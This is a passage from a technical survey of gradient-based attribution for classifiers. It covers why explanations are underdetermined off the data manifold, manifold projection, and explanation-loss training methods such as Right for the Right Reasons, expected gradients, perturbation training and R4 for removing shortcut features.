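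Anders and colleagues give a more concrete example, in which a lender's model has a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The lender then adds a column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression $1000(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{tax}})$ is zero for every applicant, so adding it to the logit changes no decision. But the weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on tax. Gender's share of the total absolute gradient falls from 90% to less than 0.1%, although changing an applicant's gender moves the logit by 1.8 in both models.

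### The off-manifold theorem

The pixels in a photograph are strongly related, though not by one exact linear rule, so realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in a standard set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure is 216 of 3,072.

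The data manifold idealises the set of realistic inputs as a surface $S$ of dimension $d$ inside the $D$-dimensional input space. At each point on $S$, $d$ tangent directions lead along the surface to other realistic inputs, and $D - d$ perpendicular directions lead away from it.

Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier output $g$ and any target map $h$, there is another function $\tilde g$ such that, at every point $x$ on $S$,

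$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_i}(x) - h_i(x)\Big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}.$$

The two functions have the same training, validation and test loss, but the gradient map of $\tilde g$ is close to the target. When the data lie on a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, the mean squared error between the map and the target is below 0.01.

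The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth, closed surface that does not cross itself, and that $d$ is much smaller than $D$. It also assumes that the function $g$ has bounded derivatives and that the target varies smoothly. Both maps are rescaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This preserves the relative scores of a map's entries and ensures that two entries never differ by more than 1.

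The proof is easiest to follow when the manifold is flat. Choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the manifold and the others are zero on it, and define

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i(x_1, \dots, x_d)\,x_i.$$

On the manifold, the added terms are zero because each contains a factor $x_i = 0$, so the output and its derivatives along the manifold stay the same. But the derivative with respect to each perpendicular coordinate becomes $h_i$. Only the $d$ tangent entries can differ from the target, each by at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most $d/D$.

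For a curved manifold, the same construction works in a small region around each point, using coordinates that flatten the manifold there. The proof then blends the local functions using smooth weights that sum to 1 everywhere. Because the local functions all agree on the manifold and the derivatives of the weights sum to zero, blending doesn't change the outputs or the chosen gradients there.

Counting entries this way requires coordinates that line up with the manifold, and pixels usually don't. If the $D$ pixels within each image all had the same brightness, and only that brightness varied between images, the manifold would be one-dimensional. The entries of the gradient would then have to add up to the rate at which the output changes with overall brightness. If that rate is positive, no equivalent model can have a map that is negative at every pixel, however small $d/D$ is. In terms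 of pixels, the theorem allows a free choice of the part of the map perpendicular to the manifold, which is nearly the whole map for a target unrelated to the data.

### What ordinary training does with the freedom

The theorem guarantees that an equivalent function exists, but not that training would find it or that a network of a given size could represent it. It also does not limit how sharply the function may change just off the manifold, and stability training tries to reduce this curvature. Real images also contain noise, so they lie near a manifold rather than exactly on one.

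Melamed and colleagues analysed training in a simple two-layer ReLU network with a fixed second layer and data in a flat subspace. The first-layer weights behave like the pair of weights in the linear example. Their components perpendicular to the data receive no training signal, so they keep their random initial values. If half the units are active and half the directions are perpendicular to the data, the perpendicular part of the gradient very probably has a length between 0.35 and 0.71. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies this result to explanations. In such a network, part of the gradient map consists of random values set before training.

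Two common choices reduce this part. Smaller initial weights make it smaller from the start, and weight decay multiplies it by a constant factor below 1 at every step. In the two-feature example, a very small amount of weight decay would eventually bring the weights to about $(0.6, 1.2)$, the shortest weight vector that gives the right outputs.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a trained convolutional network's gradient is perpendicular to the data manifold. They generated images of handwritten digits from ten numbers each, so they knew the tangent directions exactly. On average, the tangent part of the gradient was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Squared lengths add, so roughly 90% of the squared gradient pointed off the manifold, although the network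 classified more than 99% of test images correctly. Adversarial training raised the length ratio from 0.31 to 0.68. They also proved that perfect test accuracy does not guarantee a tangent gradient, by constructing a problem in which the gradient is tangent for about half the examples and perpendicular for the rest.

Ordinarily trained models that make the same predictions often get different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of pairs of such models in 93,510 comparisons across 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations were more similar between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, than between models of different types. However, the models had to agree only on the predicted label, not on its probability, so some of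 the disagreement between explanations may reflect real differences in how the models behave on the data.

### A shift shared by all logits

A classifier's logit gradients are also undetermined for a reason that does not depend on a data manifold. Softmax gives the class with logit $s_c$ the probability $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Adding the same function $k(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^{k(x)}$, which cancels. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, this leaves every probability unchanged but adds $\nabla k$ to the gradient of every logit. Since $k$ can be any differentiable function, a logit's gradient at a given input can be any vector.

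Suppose an X-ray classifier has a pneumonia logit of $3t + u$ and a healthy logit of 0, where $t$ is the hospital tag and $u$ is the cloudiness of the lungs. Subtracting $3t$ from both logits gives $u$ for pneumonia and $-3t$ for healthy. The pneumonia logit no longer depends on the tag, so any penalty on the tag's attribution for that logit is zero. But the classifier still gives the same probability as before for every X-ray, including those with the tag erased.

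Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit removes this freedom. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla s_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla s_j,$$

and because the probabilities sum to 1, a shared shift adds $\nabla k$ to the first term and subtracts it again in the second. For the tag, this gives $3(1 - p)$ in both versions of the classifier, where $p$ is the probability of pneumonia. The cross-entropy loss is minus a log-probability, so Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the gradient of the loss already has this protection.

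But the score shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. At $p = 0.999$ the tag's score is 0.003, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate gradients this small. With two classes, the gradient of the difference between the logits avoids both problems, because it is 3 in both versions at any level of confidence. A shared shift also leaves the gradients of the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients.

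Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because the gradients partly reflect the distribution of the images rather than the classifier's decisions. They trained image classifiers with extra penalties on the gradients and curvature of the logits, then used their gradient maps to choose the least important pixels for an ordinary classifier. Replacing those pixels lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy less than replacing the pixels chosen from its own gradients. A gradient map can thus be useful without being specific to the model that produced it.

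The same problem affects networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. The network outputs a vector, and a fixed final step keeps its direction and discards its length. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) built artificial tasks in which half the image affected only the length. Attributions for the raw vector assigned that half as much as 72% of the total score. Differentiating through the final step avoids this, but Bin Zaqy and Bent caution that an attribution that ignores everything the final step discards can still miss inputs that matter.

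### Projecting onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues propose removing the off-manifold freedom by keeping only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the manifold. In the two-feature example, the tangent direction is $(1, 2)$, and projecting the weights onto it gives

$$P\,(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 + 2w_2}{5}\,(1, 2).$$

All three weight pairs project to $(0.6, 1.2)$ because each satisfies $w_1 + 2w_2 = 3$. The lender's two models also have the same projected gradient, about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, so gender again ranks first. The projected gradients match in general because the tangent part of the gradient describes how the output changes along the manifold, where the two models agree.

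Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold removes the freedom to change it off the manifold, but not the freedom to shift all the logits by the same amount. Some films in the data have the tag and others don't, so subtracting $3t$ from both logits also changes the gradient along the manifold. To remove both freedoms, a developer has to project the gradient of a log-probability or of a difference between logits.

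In practice, one has to estimate the tangent directions. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This requires neighbours that are slight variations of the image. CIFAR-10 photographs have too few, so for those they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. The derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the code show which small changes produce other realistic images, and the strongest of these directions approximate the tangent space. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images such as ImageNet's.

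Researchers must also choose how many directions to keep. Keeping too few removes real variation in the data, while keeping nearly as many as there are pixels removes almost nothing. Bordt and colleagues note that the best image generators of the time needed codes almost as large as the images. Integrated gradients is harder to project because most points on its path lie off the manifold. Anders and colleagues therefore use the tangent directions at the original image for every step, which worked well in their tests but loses the exact guarantee.

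### What projection discards

When $x_1$ alone increases by one unit, the outputs of the three models change by 3, 1 and −5. Projection hides this difference. It also gives $x_2$ a score of 1.2 in the model $(3, 0)$, which does not use $x_2$, so the projected score is unfaithful. If a sensor fault or a new hospital later separates the two features, the models' predictions will differ, and the projected map will not show this risk. Melamed and colleagues prove that, in the simple networks they study, a small change perpendicular to the data can flip the predicted label when there are many more perpendicular directions than hidden units. Projection would also hide that weakness.

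Researchers face a similar choice with Shapley values. One version changes a feature while leaving the others alone, and the other accounts for what the feature's value implies about correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the application, because the first describes the model and the second describes relationships in the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when two features are correlated, the first version evaluates the model at some points far from any training example. This drawback is hard to avoid when looking for a shortcut. To tell whether a model relies on a hospital's tag or on the rest of the film, researchers have to test it on a film from one hospital with another hospital's tag, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

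Projected maps also tend to look convincing. Bordt and colleagues asked people which of two parts of an attribution looked more structured. In 600 comparisons, people chose the tangent part 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. But even a random vector, which contains no information about the model, looks structured after projection. Bordt and colleagues therefore consider alignment with the manifold necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

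### Meeting an explanation loss without changing the outputs

Suppose a developer starts from the model $3x_1$ and penalises the gradient with respect to $x_1$, on data where $x_2 = 2x_1$. Training could move the weights to $(0, 1.5)$, which leaves the outputs on the data unchanged and reduces the penalty to zero. This model has really stopped using $x_1$, because changing $x_1$ alone no longer affects the output.

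The following model has the same outputs on the data, and its penalty is also zero:

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 0.015\sin\big(100(2x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

The sine is zero whenever $x_2 = 2x_1$, and the gradient there is $(0, 1.5)$. Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ also gives $x_1$ a score of zero, since the path stays on the data. But the output is within 0.015 of $3x_1$ for every input. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 2 still lowers the output by about 3, so the model relies on $x_1$ as much as it did before the penalty.

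Something similar can happen in real networks. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, found that fine-tuning can substantially change an image classifier's attribution maps while the classifier still relies on much the same evidence.

Penalising the projected gradient would prevent this, but the model would then have to give up the information in $x_2$ as well, even if $x_2$ is the evidence the developer wants it to use. In the linear model, the projected score of $x_1$ is $(w_1 + 2w_2)/5$, which is zero only if the output is constant on the data.

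The developer needs an example that breaks the rule. At $(0, 2)$, the model with weights $(0, 1.5)$ outputs 3, and the model with the sine term outputs about 0. If this input were added to the training set with a correct output of 3, the ordinary task loss would be lower for the model that ignores $x_1$. For the X-ray classifier, the equivalent is a film with the tag erased and the diagnosis left unchanged.

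## Penalising attributions to features a model should ignore

Erasing the tag from films takes image editing, and the model can learn to rely on traces of a clumsy edit. A developer can instead mark the tag's pixels in a mask and penalise the model's attribution to them during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this approach for neural networks, and most later methods change only one part of its loss.

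### Right for the right reasons

For training example $n$ and feature $d$, the mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability the network gives class $k$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

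The first term is cross-entropy, the second is the explanation loss, and the third is weight decay. The explanation loss contains a gradient, so training on it requires double backpropagation. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

The loss uses log-probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit cannot reduce the penalty on a feature. Summing over the classes also keeps the penalty from fading as the classifier becomes confident. In the earlier example of a tag with a slope of 3 in the pneumonia logit, the gradient of the sum is $3(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of pneumonia. At $p = 0.999$ this is about $-3$, while the gradient of $\log p$ alone is almost zero. However, the gradient of the sum is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty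 misses the tag there.

Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by the model's accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because the model that uses the shortcut scores best. Ross and colleagues instead raise $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger $\lambda_1$ made the network's predictions no better than chance.

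Their best-known experiment is Decoy-MNIST. A small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units classified 96% of test images correctly on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They then added a 4-by-4 grey square to a random corner of every image. The square's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit in the training set and random in the test set. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, and test accuracy fell to 55%. When masks marked the squares for the attribution penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on plain MNIST. Because the squares in the test set carried no information about the digit, this recovery is evidence that the network relied on them less, and not only that its attribution maps looked better.

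A second experiment tested reliance by removing features. The researchers joined measurements of tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that either set could predict the label. An unguided network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but 81% after the researchers removed the four flower measurements. Networks trained with masks over those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

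Masks can also steer a network towards a rule that it would not otherwise learn. In a set of tiny colour images, either the four corners or three pixels in the top row were enough to tell the classes apart. Networks trained without masks learned the corner rule from every random start. Penalising attributions to the corners made them learn the top-row rule instead, but this required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 masks were enough.

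Without masks, one can train a network, penalise the features with the largest gradients, and train again. On Decoy-MNIST, one round recovered the original accuracy. Later rounds began to bring the grey squares back because the method only looks for a different rule each time, so a person still has to choose among the results.

### A shortcut with zero gradient

The penalty is weaker than these results suggest, because it penalises the gradient only at the training inputs. It therefore does not penalise the hospital tag from the first section, which adds $f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$ to the logit, where $s$ is 0 on films without a tag and 1 on films with one. The slope of $f$ is $6s(1-s)$, which is zero on every film, although the tag raises the logit by 1. Integrated gradients (IG) from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ attributes this full increase to the tag.

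An ordinary network can behave like this. Two ReLU units can compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac34)$, which is flat near 0, flat near 1, and rises by 1 in between. A network can therefore rely on a tag that is either present or absent and still have zero gradient with respect to it in both cases. The grey squares of Decoy-MNIST came in ten shades, so a network would have had to be flat at all ten to rely on them without being penalised. That is harder, and may be one reason why the gradient penalty worked so well there.

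### Other attributions in the same loss

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replace the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method splits each logit into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder $\gamma$, carrying the split forward through the network layer by layer. Their explanation loss is

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1 ,$$

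where $S$ is a marked group of features in example $i$ and $e_{i,S}$ is the importance it should have, usually zero. The scores come from the forward pass, so training needs no second derivatives and only slightly more memory than usual. A developer can also freeze the early layers and train the last few.

The method can score a group of pixels differently from the individual pixels in it. Rieger and colleagues used this on images of digits in which each class had its own colour in training and the colours were reversed in the test set. No mask can separate colour from shape by location, but a single pixel shows only colour, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. With the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%, and with a penalty on expected gradients it reached 10.0% only because the model gave the same answer for every image.

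Contextual decomposition also has a loophole. At a ReLU, the usual rule assigns $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ to the group and the rest to the remainder. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 10s)$, where $u$ is the cloudiness of the lungs, between 0 and 10, and $s$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise. The tag's part is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-10s) = 0$ in both cases, so there is no penalty, even though adding the tag lowers the unit's output from $u$ to 0.

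The gains on real data were modest. The ISIC collection of skin photographs has coloured patches in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by their colour and trained the last layers of a standard image network. On test images without patches, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with patches out of the training set gave 0.88. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but the researchers had to use small batches and could try only a few settings for it because of memory limits.

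Expected gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, is a form of IG that suits training better. It averages IG over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\Big],$$

with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1. Erion and colleagues cite earlier work in which IG made training up to 30 times slower. Expected gradients can use a single random baseline and a single $\alpha$ at each step, which adds one gradient computation, because the errors average out over training.

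This penalty detects the smooth-step shortcut. If half the films have a tag, the tag's score is $0.5$ on films with it and $-0.5$ on films without it. Using one sample at a time also makes a squared penalty stricter than squaring the score itself. The average of a squared sample is the squared score plus the variance of the samples, so the average penalty is zero only if the gradient is zero almost everywhere along the sampled paths. Positive and negative gradients that cancel in the IG score, as in the earlier example $4tu - 3t^2u$, still add to the penalty.

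Erion and colleagues mostly used expected gradients for goals that need no masks. One of their losses, for images, asks neighbouring pixels to have similar scores $\phi$:

$$\sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}| .$$

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the loss more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Another loss penalises differences between the attribution scores of genes that work together, in a model that predicts how leukaemia patients respond to drugs. It improved the predictions, but a randomly rewired gene network gave no improvement, so the benefit depended on the biological knowledge. Applying the same loss to plain gradients did not help significantly. Erion and colleagues argue that gradient penalties often change a model near the training data without changing the basis of its decisions.

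Rieger and colleagues found that expected gradients took too much time and memory to test on the skin images. Erion and colleagues, who developed the method, attribute the reported differences to errors in the other group's code and say that their method is often the faster of the two.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, let the model's own gradients choose the features. At each training step, the method replaces the $k$ features with the lowest gradients by random values, giving an altered input $\tilde x$, and minimises

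$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities moved. It discourages the network from relying on features that have low gradients. A smooth-step tag would have a gradient of zero, so the method would randomise it and penalise the change in the output. Training could then make the network stop using the tag, but it could also give the tag a large gradient, so that the method no longer randomises it. Saliency-guided training can therefore make gradients more faithful without removing a shortcut.

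When Ismail and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels of handwritten digits, accuracy fell faster after guided training than after ordinary training, for every attribution method they tried. This could be because the attribution maps were more faithful or because the network relied on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, guided training took about 75 seconds per pass through the data instead of 24 and used twice the memory.

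### From training points to the space between them

A slope of zero at the training points limits how much the output can change between them only if the slope cannot change quickly. Suppose the second derivative of $f$ is never larger than $M$ in size. The slope at a distance $a$ from a flat point is then at most $Ma$ in size, so the output can change by at most $M/4$ between two flat points one unit apart. A hidden rise of 1 therefore requires a second derivative of at least 4 in size somewhere between them. The smooth step's second derivative reaches 6.

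Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse the same problem for Gaussian-process regression. This method starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data. Its main setting is the length scale $\ell$, which is roughly how far an input has to move before the output can change much, so a long length scale means a smooth function. They give the model the training outputs and also tell it that the slope in an irrelevant feature $x_2$ is zero at every training point. With $\tau$ as the average of $1/\ell^2$, their theorem says that changing $x_2$ by $\delta$ still moves the output:

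$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; 2\delta\tau\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ omits constants, and the proof relies on approximations, so the exact powers matter less than the factor $\tau$ in front. The dependence on $x_2$ can become small only if $\tau$ is small, meaning that the function is very smooth. A small lower bound does not guarantee a small change, so the theorem shows that smoothing is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

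Smoothing reduces accuracy because it also limits how the model can use the relevant features. A separate length scale for $x_2$ would avoid this, but a neural network has no such setting, and weight decay smooths the model's response to every feature at once. Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that separates points in a plane and should ignore their height. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but bent in between, and it became straight only with strong weight decay.

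### Training on altered inputs

Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \rho\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + \varepsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big).$$

The mask $m_n$ restricts the changes to irrelevant features, $\kappa$ is the largest change to any one of them, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the second term. This loss contains no attribution. For the smooth-step tag, $\kappa = 1$ would allow the tag to be erased completely, so the loss would reveal the shortcut. With $\kappa = 0.1$, moving $s$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the logit by only 0.028, which would barely change the loss. Ross and colleagues had avoided altering inputs because someone has to decide how to alter each kind of data.

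Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise. Another searches for a harmful change with seven gradient steps, as in adversarial training. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values for each marked pixel through the network and computes a range that must contain every possible output. Heo and colleagues also prove that, in a Gaussian process, the remaining dependence on $x_2$ is at most proportional to $C$, the greatest distance from any input to the nearest one on which training succeeded. If training succeeds everywhere, $C$ is zero and no smoothing is necessary.

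It is hard to train a model to ignore irrelevant features everywhere when there are many of them. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$ in training, and the one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. If a linear model is trained with independent random noise of variance 1 added to the irrelevant features, each of them gets a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant feature gets $K/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$ and $D = 10$, the irrelevant features together have half the weight. With $D = 990$, they have 99% of it, because independent noise averages out over many features. The worst-case change would shift all the irrelevant features in the same direction and so would not average out, but a search for it in a deep network may fail.

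Heo and colleagues tested these methods on the ISIC skin photographs, photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and a harder version of Decoy-MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image and changes sides. They replaced the background of the leaf test images with a constant colour. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group, such as one digit or the benign skin images without a patch.

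| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Intervals | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

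The jump on Decoy-MNIST comes from combining methods with opposite weaknesses. The gradient penalty shrank the gradients on both the decoy and the digit. The typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023 after training, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. Interval training left a much larger gradient on the decoy, 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit. A small explanation loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has shifted its reliance from the decoy to the digit.

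IG detects the smooth step, which closes a loophole in theory, but a penalty on IG reached only 17.6% on Decoy-MNIST, well below the gradient penalty. The weak results for contextual decomposition may simply be because Heo and colleagues, unlike Rieger and colleagues, did not start from a pre-trained network. Heo and colleagues also chose their Decoy-MNIST settings using images with misleading decoys, which a developer may not have.

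To test how much the networks trained on the skin images still relied on the patches, the researchers painted over the patch in benign images with its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with intervals. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 17 points on the painted images, but on average both networks still depended on the patch. On the same data, training took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty, 2.2 times with intervals and 4.9 times with the search. Adding the gradient penalty raised the figure for intervals to 3.5 and the figure for the search to 7.0.

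### R4: the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to gradients but penalise them throughout a neighbourhood of each training input. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2 .$$

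R4 moves only the marked features, by at most $\epsilon$, and penalises the greatest length that the marked part of the gradient reaches. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, with $s$ kept between 0 and 1, the penalty on the smooth step is 0.54, while the output changes by 0.028 over the same distance. R4 therefore responds more strongly than perturbation training to a shortcut that begins just outside the training data.

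The penalty also directly limits how much the model relies on the marked features. If the marked part of the gradient is never longer than $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, then by the mean value theorem, moving the marked features a distance $r$ within that neighbourhood changes the output by at most $\delta r$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, by assuming that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian. The simpler argument does not need this assumption, which is false in general. The earlier sine example has a modest slope but a very large second derivative.

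The largest gradient is again too hard to find exactly. Rand-R4 takes the largest gradient among several random points, and Adv-R4 searches with gradient steps, but both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 uses intervals to compute an upper bound on the gradient, though this bound may be far above the true maximum.

For images, the formulas given for all three approximations measure how much the gradient changes from its value at $x$, not how large the gradient is. Taken literally, they would not penalise a tag that contributes $3s$, because its gradient is 3 everywhere. The text version uses the size of the gradient, as the objective does. A developer implementing the method should follow the objective.

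The tests covered six datasets: three with planted shortcuts (digits, skin images and film reviews) and three with shortcuts already in the data (ISIC, the leaves and a subset of ImageNet). The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of them, using the original form of Decoy-MNIST.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Skin, planted | Skin, ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
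| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| SmoothGrad penalty | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The best version of R4 beat the best earlier method by six or seven points on each dataset, but which version was best differed between datasets. Some results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for Rand-R4 on the leaves. On the ImageNet images, Adv-R4 matched the unguided network's accuracy of 99.1% and was much less sensitive to noise in the irrelevant regions than in the relevant ones.

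Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough for R4 to mitigate the shortcuts. On Decoy-MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy at every proportion of masked examples they tried except zero. The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered relevant features, while masks that were slightly too small did little harm.

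Removing masks hardly changed the worst-group accuracy of the older methods that used weight decay, as long as the weight decay stayed at its usual strength. Changing the weight decay quickly lowered that accuracy. Some of the gains that earlier studies credited to explanation losses may therefore come from weight decay, which fits the analysis by Heo and colleagues. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy-MNIST, so weight decay cannot explain its result there.

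Interval arithmetic takes up to four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass. The intervals also widen from layer to layer, which is a bigger difficulty. The accuracy of Cert-R4 dropped sharply when the researchers changed the size of the network, and they used only the other two versions on larger networks such as ResNet-18.

### Outside the neighbourhood and outside the mask

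R4 constrains the model only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training inputs. The pair of ReLU units described above is flat for $s$ below 0.25 and above 0.75. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its R4 penalty is zero for films with and without the tag, yet the tag still raises the logit by 1. Training on altered inputs with $\kappa = 0.2$ would miss this step too. Ruling out such a step on every film requires a neighbourhood that extends from a film with the tag to the same film without it. For a bright metal token on a dark background, that is nearly the full range of pixel values, and interval bounds become looser as the range grows.

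A neighbourhood that large restricts the model on inputs unlike the training data, where the off-manifold freedom described in the previous section would otherwise leave it unconstrained, but only for the marked features. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model discouraged from using one shortcut may rely more heavily on another, and they leave finding every shortcut to whoever makes the masks. That may be impossible for chest X-rays. Most regions of the NIH films that Zech and colleagues examined revealed which hospital the film came from, so a mask that covered all of them would also cover most of the patient.

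## Whether explanation losses change the model or only its explanation

When Ross and colleagues penalised attribution to the grey squares of Decoy-MNIST, accuracy recovered on test images where the squares were useless, so the penalty had changed the network. Few image studies include such a direct test. Dembinsky and colleagues note that earlier work mostly measured how well the new maps matched human masks. *CAMAL* (2026), for example, raises Grad-CAM scores inside a mask and lowers them outside it. This is expected to bias the model to rely on the masked region, but a closer match between map and mask would not by itself show that it does.

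### What would separate the two outcomes

Four measurements of a trained classifier help to tell a changed model from a changed map:

- Accuracy after scrambling the shortcut. The test images still contain the shortcut but at random, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes.
- Accuracy on images that contain only the relevant object, and on images that contain only the shortcut.
- Plausibility, measured as the share of attribution that falls on the object.
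- Faithfulness, measured by removing pixels in the order of their scores.

An X-ray classifier that has stopped relying on the hospital tag should be as accurate on films with randomly swapped tags as on the original films. If only the attribution map has changed, plausibility will rise, but accuracy on films with swapped tags and on films that show only the tag will not change. Faithfulness should then fall, because the map leaves out a tag that the classifier still uses.

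### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

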